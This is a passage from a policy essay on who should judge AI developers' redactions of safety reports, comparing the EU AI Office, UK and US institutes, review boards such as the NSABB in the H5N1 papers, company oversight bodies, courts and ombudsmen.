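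Under that chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office its full safety framework and, by the time it puts a model on the market, a full model report. The report describes the model, the results of the risk assessment, the safeguards and the reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable, and it includes any available reports from outside evaluators. The signatory may redact this copy only where national security law requires it. Signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. As in California, a developer can thus cite commercial reasons for withholding information from the public, but in Europe a public official can read the full text.

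Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. It can demand the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses access, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, far above California's $1 million per violation.

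Article 78 of the Act restricts what the Commission can do with the information. Everyone involved in applying the Act must keep what they learn confidential, to protect trade secrets, source code and other business information, as well as "public and national security interests". Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their work. Trade secret protection has exceptions, taken from a 2016 EU directive, for cases such as revealing misconduct in the general public interest. But the Act contains no general power to publish a safety report over the developer's objections.

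| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it receives | models, often before release, on terms the developer accepts | models that developers submit voluntarily | full frameworks and model reports from signatories, incident reports, and whatever the Commission requests under the Act |
| What it may publish | some results for named models, general trends | methods and guidance; no model assessments since June 2026 | guidance and its own decisions, within the limits of Article 78 |
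| Who approves publication | unclear; ministers cite commercial and security sensitivities | White House officials, in practice | the Commission |
| Can it overrule a redaction? | no | no | no, but it can read the deleted text |

A developer can't hide a bad result from the AI Office just by deleting it from the public version, and some American state bills would have given attorneys general a similar right to read full copies. But the public learns little from a confidential review. The AI Office could follow METR's example without breaching Article 78 by publishing a short opinion on whether each signatory's summary fairly reflects the full report, though the code does not require this.

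### Governments' own reasons for secrecy

A model that finds software flaws is useful to spies as well as criminals. The NSA, which picks the covered models under Trump's order, protects American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. Such an agency may prefer to keep a model's abilities secret, even if publishing them would help hospitals and banks defend themselves. Governments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, as critics say the US Air Force did over the plane crash in *United States v. Reynolds*.

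Industrial policy creates another conflict of interest. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain is investing £1.6 billion in its own AI capabilities, including £500 million directly in British AI firms (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a March 2026 answer, Narayan linked the AI Security Institute's work with the national security community to AI's potential for British growth (Parallel Parliament). A government with money in local firms might want to hide their failings or publicise those of foreign rivals. This conflict has not yet mattered much because the institute has mostly tested American models. The Commission could face the same conflict over Mistral, a French developer that signed the code.

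Diplomacy has already interfered with a review. In September 2026 the Trump administration, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. This is a respectable reason, because a foreign agency could leak a model that can break into networks, but it would also suit a government that wanted to control who else understood such a model.

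By then Anthropic had already released one model without the institute having access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a House of Commons committee chair. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 at its release, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to be following Washington's request, but it isn't certain that the request explains Anthropic's decision.

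The block did not last. In October, Narayan announced in a London speech that Britain would be able to test the most powerful models before their release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An institute whose access to models depends on diplomacy is in a weak position to dispute a developer's redactions.

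A legal right to documents would not entirely solve the problem. The EU's code allows redactions that national security law requires, so American officials could probably keep a test result from the AI Office by classifying it.

### The review of GPT-5.6

The American government has also kept its own reviews secret. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was delaying the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models and limiting them to a small group of vetted partners. It called this a short-term step and did not name the partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI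 to limit next model release* (2026) quotes the same memo, in which he wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model". After weeks of testing, officials cleared a wider release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) summarises a 9 July TechCrunch article about the lack of transparency in how officials evaluate and approve frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable. Companies also didn't know what they had to do. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI strategy argues that even the administration didn't seem to know what would satisfy it. He also warns that the standard it was trying to write might never become public, because the executive order relies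 on classified tests. His criticism is more persuasive because he supports government action on catastrophic risk. He notes that his views are not OpenAI's.

Officials have some grounds for secrecy, because a published list of tests would show adversaries which abilities worry the US government, and companies could train their models to pass. But the government could have said, without helping any attacker, which agencies took part, how long they tested the model and whether they asked for changes. The officials who reviewed OpenAI's model thus made their own withholding decision, which outsiders could not check. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a similar shift, with decisions about who may use frontier models moving from open politics into national security.

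### Elections, legislators and courts

Defenders of government review can accept all this and reply that the state's interests at least differ from the developer's. A ministry usually has little reason to care whether a rival copies a company's data filter. In June 2026 OpenAI wanted a broad release and the government wanted a narrow one, so neither was simply following the other's wishes. Officials also answer to voters, legislators and judges, while a developer's critics can sue it or stop buying its products but can't vote out its board.

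The dispute over Anthropic's models partly supports this reply. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. At the end of the month the department withdrew the restrictions but reserved the right to reconsider, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Anthropic was also negotiating with officials, so the lawsuit may not be why the department withdrew them.

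This was an easy case for accountability because everyone could see that the models had vanished. Legislators have made less progress with unpublished assessments. Members of Congress began asking in August why the center's reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by November. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, the British committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when members were away.

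Elections could do more. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, and their subpoenas could obtain assessments that no journalist has seen. But voters choose between candidates on dozens of issues, and they can punish a bad withholding decision only if they find out about it.

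The benefit of differing interests also depends on who can block publication. Suppose, in the illustrative model, that secrecy about half the items is worth 4 to the developer and nothing to the state, and that the reverse is true of the other half. Both know exactly how harmful publication would be. Each would wrongly withhold a fifth of the items in which it has a stake, or 10% of all items.

| Who can keep an item secret | Share of all items wrongly withheld |
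|---|---|
| the developer alone | 10% |
| the state alone | 10% |
| either one | 20% |
| only both together | 0% |

The British and American arrangements are closest to the third row. A developer can refuse access or insist on nondisclosure, and officials can decline to publish what they find, so a government reviewer can become a second source of over-withholding. The last row lets either side publish without the other's consent, so although it looks ideal, it brings back the unilateralist's curse once their estimates contain errors.

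It would be safer to have someone without a stake judge each claim. Government officials are well placed to judge a company's trade secret claims, at least where their government has no money in a competitor. Passages that their own intelligence agencies want to keep secret need a reviewer outside the executive, because officials are badly placed to judge them.

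## The case for standing review boards

A standing board is one possible reviewer outside both the company and the executive. It is a fixed group of people from several professions who hear disputed cases, vote and publish their reasons. For the deleted paragraph about filtering dangerous biology out of training data, a biologist can say whether the list of topics would help an attacker, and an engineer can say whether the cut-off score would help a rival. Neither is specially trained to weigh those harms against the public's interest in knowing. A board can bring both together with a lawyer, a security specialist and someone from outside the industry, and make them persuade one another.

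When a board publishes its reasons, it also helps other developers predict its decisions. Suppose it rules that a developer may delete from a paper the cut-off score it used to remove data, but must publish the share of data removed. A second developer with a similar passage then knows what to expect, and readers can complain if the board treats the second case differently. Auditors hired separately by each company have no duty to be consistent with one another.

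Several judges can also be more accurate than one. In the illustrative model used earlier, a reviewer whose estimate of harm can be off by up to 8 in either direction decides 20% of items wrongly, which is no better than the biased developer. If five such reviewers make independent errors and act on their average estimate, they decide about 8% wrongly. But if all five rely on the same mistaken briefing, they make identical errors and still decide 20% wrongly.

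### What makes a board independent

Four conditions matter most for a standing review board. People with a stake in the verdicts should not choose a majority of the members. Funding should be fixed years in advance, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome decision. Members need fixed terms and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. The board also needs a right to the documents it requests, because a company that chooses what the board sees can largely determine the verdict.

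Fixed terms can be weak protection against dismissal. Members of the US National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, serve staggered six-year terms so that they don't all leave at once. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reports that on 24 April 2026 all 22 members received an email dismissing them immediately and without explanation.

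### The bird flu papers

The closest precedent for weighing an information hazard in this way comes from biology. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, scientists feared that the government would censor their work. Many pressed for self-regulation with the help of an advisory board, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) first met in 2005. It could review a paper only at the government's request, and its advice was not binding. By January 2012 it had received six papers.

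Two of the papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in flu research. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*, and the government asked the board whether and how the journals should publish them.

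Eight members received the manuscripts on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after reading, and the rest of the board soon joined the review. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments, which would go only to approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended a restriction before. Members explained in *Science* that they had been unanimous, and that the potential harm was unusually great and exceeded the benefits of full publication. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their article.

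The health department, which includes NIH, accepted the advice and passed it to the authors and journals. Both editors reserved judgement until the government explained how genuine researchers would get the missing details. The government had no system for this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, mostly academic flu researchers, to Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work. The participants preferred full publication and agreed that redaction was not viable. Nobody could quickly build a confidential channel to recipients in many countries, and some thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the deleted details anyway, because the methods weren't new.

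The government then asked the board to consider revised versions. On 29 and 30 March members read them in silence for two hours, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's they voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions, after some scientific clarifications. Both sides gave their reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012):

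| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Would Fouchier's paper enable misuse soon? | no, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | yes, because they appeared to be as lethal as the original strain |
| Would publication help public health? | yes, through better surveillance and decisions about vaccines | perhaps, but not soon, and it might distract from mutations that matter more in nature |
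| Would secrecy harm international cooperation on flu? | yes, other countries might think the US was hiding useful information | cooperation matters, but the benefits of publishing would probably not be fully realised in the near term |

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board also said that it generally supports unrestricted publication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold information, and an AI board could adopt it almost unchanged. The test would be stricter than SB 53, which accepts trade secrecy alone as a reason for withholding.

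### Why the board reversed

New facts explain part of the change. In Geneva, the researchers clarified that the altered viruses didn't necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. New information about how the virus was evolving in the wild also strengthened the case for surveillance. But David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, told *Nature* he had seen no new data suggesting that the altered viruses were less virulent than the original.

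The other part of the explanation is that the board had lost its preferred option. NIH director Francis Collins told members that export controls and other countries' freedom of information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly. Maher explains in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that this left a choice between full publication and none. Board member Kenneth Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the government couldn't make redaction work because no agency was willing to distribute the details. The board's acting chair, Paul Keim, still thought controlled access would have been best. The March vote therefore doesn't show that the board's first advice was mistaken.

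A board for AI developers would have an easier task in this respect. The developer holds the full text and can show it to an auditor or an official, as Anthropic did with METR, without a worldwide distribution system. Deleting a passage is therefore practical, and the board would have to judge whether the reason for deleting it is good enough.

### Critics on both sides

Some scientists accused the board of censorship, while others thought it had done too little, too late. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, said it was "set up not to do anything". About five years earlier, he and his collaborators had concluded that the government would need a system for giving sensitive findings to vetted users. He says they told the board this, to no effect. Keim replied that working out how to distribute such findings was not the board's job.

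The sharpest criticism came from board member Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, who wrote to NIH that its officials had designed the March meeting to produce the result it did. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his leaked letter, in which he complained that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research, that nobody from frontline surveillance spoke, and that the security briefing was close to useless. CIDRAP News belongs to Osterholm's research centre, but it also reported the reply from Amy Patterson of NIH in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Patterson said that NIH had sought only a rigorous discussion, that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, and that many members had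 found the briefing thorough. She added that an official from the World Health Organization and another from the US agriculture department had represented surveillance work.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the meeting was closed, but they can see the conflict of interest. NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the board, and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, was asked whether members might have feared voting against their funder. He said he would be lying if he claimed the thought had never crossed his mind, but that he had followed his conscience in favouring publication of both papers. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funds much of this research, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". On Thompson's account, the arrangement was a conflict of interest whether or not it biased anyone.

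Fouchier and Kawaoka stood to gain from publication, and the journals wanted to print their papers, so the board's task was to slow them down. An AI developer, by contrast, usually gains from withholding information. If a purely advisory board told the developer to restore a deleted passage, the developer could ignore it, and nobody outside would know unless the board published its advice.

### An idle board

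NIH did not convene the board for nearly two years after November 2012. The board's chair at the time blamed the gap on slow work on a federal policy, CIDRAP News reported. In July 2014 NIH told 11 of the 23 voting members by email that their service was ending, according to CIDRAP News' *Wholesale roster change coming for US biosecurity board*. NIH called this routine rotation and said it had extended their terms several times. Relman had "some suspicion" that members' views had played a part but no objective evidence, and Keim rejected the idea. Some private biosafety experts told Reuters that NIH had sidelined the board to protect research it funds, in an investigation reprinted by The Peninsula.

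Whichever explanation is right, NIH could silence the board by not calling a meeting. The 2024 charter, posted on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, keeps this arrangement. The health secretary appoints the chair and every voting member, and an NIH employee calls the meetings and approves the agendas. In September 2026 the page listed five of a possible 25 voting members and no meetings since November 2024.

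The board's last listed assignment was partly about AI. The government asked it how to assess the dangers of AI models and datasets in biology, and how to share results responsibly, including through structured access. AI developers now answer very similar questions for themselves.

Starting in 2013, the US government acted on the funder's conflict of interest by requiring certain flu experiments to get approval from the health department as well as from the agency that would pay for them. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that the extra review was meant to provide some independence. But this policy and later ones cover only government-funded research, and Epstein thinks that extending them to private research would take new regulations or legislation. A condition on government funding would do even less to constrain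 AI companies that pay for their own research.

### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

Two frontier developers have created their own oversight bodies. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. In November 2025, the Associated Press still described the committee as a four-person panel led by Kolter.

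The committee can delay a model's release until OpenAI has dealt with its safety concerns. It can also demand reports from management, which gives it better access to documents than the biosecurity board had. But its members come from OpenAI's own governing board. Kolter is somewhat more detached than a normal director, since the 2025 restructuring gave him a seat on the board of the non-profit foundation that controls the company but only observer rights on the company's own board. He declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, saying its proceedings are confidential, so the public can't tell how strict it is.

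Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and elect a share of Anthropic's directors that was designed to grow to a majority. By early 2026 the chair was Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, and the trustees included Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. The trust comes closer to independent appointment than OpenAI's committee does, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

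Neither company has publicly given its body the job of ruling on redactions. The trustees can influence Anthropic's disclosures indirectly, through the directors they elect or by asking for an outside review of a risk report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to both bodies, and that the company then publish a plan saying which recommendations it intends to follow. An evaluator who thought a redaction was hiding something could use the same route. The concern would still stay inside the company, though. For particularly serious cases, Charnock, Williams and colleagues want a further step to a government body.

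### Meta and the cross-check inquiry

Meta, then called Facebook, created a body with much greater formal independence. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $130 million into a separate trust to fund the board and added $150 million in 2022. Members serve fixed three-year terms, and Meta can't dismiss them for their rulings. The company has promised to obey rulings on individual posts, and the board publishes its reasons. But Meta holds the documents, and the board's rules let the company decline a request for information, for example if it considers the information unnecessary or sees a privacy problem.

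Relying on Facebook for information weakened the Oversight Board's review of the company's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two only in part. It also did not mention cross-check until the board asked whether Trump's account had gone through ordinary moderation. This programme gave extra review to posts by celebrities, politicians and other important users before the company removed them. Facebook then said that it applied to only a "small number of decisions".

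In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board said the next month that the company had "not been fully forthcoming". The company admitted that its phrase could seem misleading and asked the board to examine the programme. In December 2022 the board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta claimed was its purpose. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt most of them at least in part and rejected several.

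The 2022 inquiry shows that a board with expertise, money and public attention can get a good deal out of a company. But only a leak revealed how large the programme was. The board had asked a sensible question but couldn't check the answer. An AI board that read only the documents a developer chose to send would be equally vulnerable, particularly to omissions.

| Body | Who chooses the members | What it can see | Power over publication |
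|---|---|---|---|
| US biosecurity board | the health secretary | what the government sends it | advice, when asked |
| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's governing board | reports it demands from management | can delay a model; no announced role in redactions |
| Anthropic's trust | the trustees | outside reviews it may request, and notice of some major decisions | elects directors; no announced role in redactions |
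| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, later with the board's involvement | what it asks for, unless Meta declines | publishes its own rulings but can't release Meta's documents |

### Proposals for AI

Few existing proposals for independent AI boards would have them review a developer's decision to withhold findings. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards subject to the government's final approval. It would discipline careless auditors but would not decide whether a particular finding was too dangerous to publish. In 2022 Percy Liang and three colleagues at Stanford proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to large AI models. Researchers would submit a plan describing their aims, the access they needed and how they would manage the risks. The developer would still make the final decision, so the board would have about as much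 power over AI companies as the NSABB had over the journals.

A board for withholding decisions could combine parts of these designs. Developers would redact first, and an auditor with the full text would approve the easy cases. When the auditor and the developer disagreed, a few members of the board would read the passage on the developer's premises, rule within a fixed period and publish their reasons and any dissent. If the board ruled against the developer, legislators could require it to restore the passage or explain publicly why it refuses.

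### Speed, cost and expertise

The biosecurity board needed five and a half weeks to give its first advice on two papers, and more than five months passed before its final vote. At that pace no board could approve every deletion in every system card before release. Most deletions could wait, but a board would need a duty member who can decide on an urgent warning in a day.

Money is a smaller problem. The biosecurity board's charter estimates its annual cost at $147,127, plus $43,539 for a fifth of one person's time. That is less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a single audit at their lowest level. The small budget helps explain why the board relied on NIH for almost everything, including its experts. Meta's board has had far more money, and its members can commission their own research.

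Experts with no stake in the result are harder to find. According to Keim, even the 12 members who voted to publish Fouchier's paper were uneasy about how dangerous his virus was, and the people who knew most about it were Fouchier and others in his field. AI developers have a similar advantage in knowledge over any outsider, and many of the academics who could advise a board have taken money from the industry. Osterholm's remedy was to bring in disinterested experts. Where none exist, a board could hear experts with interests on opposite sides, as courts do, and leave the vote to members who have nothing to gain. Ehrlich, a retired judge on the biosecurity board who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, later compared the dispute to the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and quarrel over what it is, but he thought the argument had been worth having (Ehrlich,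 2014, *H5N1*).

A review board can make disagreement among its members public, which a single auditor can't. In the vote on Fouchier's paper, a third of the members thought publication was dangerous, and anyone affected by the decision could read why they were outvoted. The majority could still have been wrong about the virus, but people who doubt a developer's redaction today have no comparable dissent to read. A board would be worth its delays mainly in the few cases where informed people disagree that much.

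## The case for courts, tribunals and ombudsmen

Courts already exist, whereas legislators or developers would have to set up a review board for AI. A judge can also order a company to produce a document it wants to withhold. American federal judges meet most of the conditions for an independent board, since they serve for life, Congress can't cut their pay and neither side in a dispute chooses them. But state judges, who would hear many cases under laws like California's, often have to win elections.

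Courts usually review secrecy after the fact. The developer deletes a passage and publishes the rest. If somebody objects, a neutral official reads the passage in private, rules on it and publishes the reasons. The developer can still act quickly, and the official spends time only on disputed passages. Lawyers worked out most of these methods in disputes over government records, where the party that wants secrecy is a public agency.

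### The itemised list

In the early 1970s Robert Vaughn, a law professor studying the US Civil Service Commission, asked for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The commission claimed three exemptions, including personal privacy, for what were probably many hundreds of pages. The trial judge accepted the commission's only evidence about their contents, a sworn statement of the responsible official's opinion that the law didn't require disclosure.

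In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington sent a secrecy case back and explained why anyone who contests a secrecy claim is "comparatively helpless". Only the side that wants secrecy knows what the document says, so the other side can do little more than argue that the exemption is narrow. The judges also thought that the existing procedure encouraged agencies to claim too much. An agency lost little by refusing, and the more pages it withheld, the harder its claim was to check. It could even show the court a few clearly exempt pages and persuade it that the rest were exempt too. The judges called it "preposterous" to contend that all of the information was equally exempt under all three exemptions claimed.

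They therefore required an itemised list, which lawyers now call a Vaughn index. The agency divides the document into parts and states which exemption covers each part and why, in enough detail for an opponent to contest the claim but without revealing the contents. The two sides drop the items they agree on, and the judge rules on the rest one by one. In *Founding Church of Scientology v. Bell* (1979), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the list must include everything the agency withholds, in whole or in part.

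A rule like this would have required OpenAI to say which of its two reasons, competition or safety, applied to each detail it left out of its GPT-4 report. That includes the hardware, where the safety argument is hard to see. SB 53 already requires developers to describe their redactions, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for rejecting vague descriptions.

### Private inspection and special masters

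The people who write a list of withheld documents may describe them dishonestly, so judges can also read the disputed pages alone, which lawyers call inspection *in camera*. The D.C. Circuit warned that a judge can't study thousands of pages as closely as an interested opponent would, and that nobody is there to point out what the judge has missed.

To save the judge's time, the court suggested that the judge appoint a special master to examine the documents and evaluate the claims. In a dispute over a system card, the master could be a biologist or a security engineer. British courts have used special advocates since the late 1990s to make up for the missing opponent. These security-cleared lawyers see secret evidence and argue on behalf of someone who can't see it, though they generally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. In an AI case, an outside evaluator such as METR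 could advise the special advocate.

A Vaughn index, the itemised list of withheld material, may be unnecessary if a judge reads everything and explains the result. The Justice Department summarises a case in which the court refused a requester's request for one because a magistrate and then the judge had read all the documents and ruled on each exemption in writing. The court thought this had served the same purpose.

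Judges haven't always had this power over military and diplomatic secrets. Earlier in 1973, the Supreme Court held in *EPA v. Mink* that once the president had classified a record as secret, a judge in a freedom of information case could not inquire further. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, so that judges could read classified records and check whether the classification was proper.

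### United States v. Reynolds

The best-known case in which American judges accepted a secrecy claim without reading the document began with a plane crash. On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying nine crew and four civilian observers took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the crew and three of the civilians.

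The three civilians' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew. The government first objected that Air Force regulations kept such reports internal. The Secretary of the Air Force added that the plane had been on "a highly secret mission" only after the trial judge had ruled for the widows. The Air Force offered to let the survivors testify about anything that wasn't classified. The judge ordered the government to show him the report so that he could decide whether it contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated the Air Force's negligence as proven and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed.

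The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), with three justices dissenting. Under its test, the head of the department must make a formal claim of privilege after personally considering the matter, and the judge must decide whether the circumstances justify the claim. If the circumstances show a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing it, even in private. The more a litigant needs a document, the harder the judge should probe the claim, but no need overrides the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake. The majority doubted the widows' need because the widows had turned down the chance to question the survivors. The widows later settled for 75% of the original award.

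In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father had died in the crash, learned online that the government had declassified old accident reports, and she ordered the one on Waycross. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report showed that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew caused the crash, and that the secret project had nothing to do with it. The families said the Air Force's sworn statements had been false. The Supreme Court declined to reopen the case in 2003, so the families sued in a lower court to overturn the settlement as a fraud on the court and recover the rest of the money.

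The families lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005), where the Third Circuit defined fraud on the court as an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, aimed at the court itself, that in fact deceives it. Because they alleged perjury, the families also had to show that the Air Force's statements had no truthful interpretation. The Secretary had sworn that it would be harmful to disclose the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance". The judges took "its" to mean the bomber as well as the equipment, as the widows' own lawyers had in their Supreme Court brief. On that reading, the Secretary's claim covered a report on how a B-29 had failed.

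Critics see *Reynolds* as proof that officials will hide their mistakes behind national security if judges let them. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* says the withheld report contained evidence of negligence but no secrets. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argues, in a book summarised by the science policy group FAS, that the justices could soundly have either upheld the widows' award or had a judge read the report in private.

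The claim may instead have been reasonable when the Air Force made it. The justices decided the case during the Korean War, at what they called "a time of vigorous preparation for national defense". The Third Circuit noted that the report named the electronics squadron and stated that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or more. The court also thought that, fifty years later, it was nearly impossible to know which details would have interested a Soviet spy.

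Both readings go slightly too far. The families' defeat doesn't show that the secrecy was justified, because the judges ruled only on whether the sworn statements could be truthful and said they didn't need to decide whether the details were sensitive. But a squadron's name that looks harmless in 2000 may have been sensitive in 1948. The strongest criticism is about procedure, since a judge who read the report could have kept the squadron and the altitude secret and released the maintenance findings the widows needed.

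*Reynolds* has limited direct force for AI developers, because the privilege belongs to the government and a private party can't claim it. Officials could still claim it in a lawsuit about a model whose hacking abilities they consider a military matter. The justices also mentioned a criminal-law rule under which the government may keep its evidence secret only if it lets the defendant go free, but they declined to extend it to civil suits. A legislature could apply a similar rule to developers, so that a company that refused to show a judge a passage could not use it as evidence that its model was safe. Brundage and colleagues' rule on adverse inferences works in much the same way.

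### The EU's Hearing Officer

European competition law has a faster procedure. When the European Commission investigates a cartel, it collects internal documents from many companies, shows some of them to the accused and publishes a decision. Each company marks what it considers confidential, gives reasons and supplies a version without those passages. If Commission officials reject a confidentiality claim and the company still objects, the company can take the dispute to the Hearing Officer, who is outside the investigating team.

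Under rules adopted in 2011, the Hearing Officer can find that the information isn't confidential, or that it is confidential but the interest in disclosing it is more important. The decision must give reasons, and the Commission must wait at least a week before disclosing anything, during which the company can ask the EU courts to intervene. The delay addresses the problem in a 1986 case, *AKZO Chemie*, in which the Commission had passed a company's documents to a competitor before the company could challenge the decision.

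European judges have also developed a test under which information deserves protection if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at risk is worth protecting. Companies have argued that details of a cartel should stay secret because the victims could use them to sue for damages, but the courts have held that this interest doesn't merit protection. A similar test would stop AI developers from withholding a bad result for fear of lawsuits or embarrassment. The courts normally treat commercial information as historical once it is five years old. For AI the period would have to be much shorter, perhaps a year, because training methods go out of date quickly.

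The officials who dispute a deletion in this procedure have already read the deleted text, so outsiders don't have to guess that the deletion is unjustified. The AI Office also holds signatories' full model reports, but it would need a new power to publish. A Hearing Officer used to reviewing price lists would need expert help with virology. The Hearing Officer also works for the Commission, so is less independent than a court.

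### Ombudsmen and information commissioners

A lawsuit is expensive, whereas a complaint to an ombudsman is normally free and needs no lawyer. The European Ombudsman investigates complaints against EU institutions and can inspect documents they have withheld, but can only recommend releasing them. Canada's Information Commissioner had similarly limited powers until 2019, when Parliament added the power to issue binding orders. Britain's Information Commissioner can order public bodies to disclose information, and either side can appeal to a tribunal.

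An official who has read the withheld passage can tell the public whether the stated reason for withholding it is honest, even without the power to give orders. An institution that rejects the official's recommendation must then do so openly. This pressure works best on bodies that depend on public trust or parliamentary funding, while a company might accept the brief bad press.

Ombudsmen mostly supervise public bodies, so a complaint about a developer would normally fall outside their powers. In Europe there may be an indirect route, because anyone can ask the Commission for a document it holds. The law on public access protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A researcher could request a developer's model report and, if refused, complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission would presumably rely on its confidentiality duties under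 the AI Act. The Ombudsman could not overrule it, but an independent official would have read the report.

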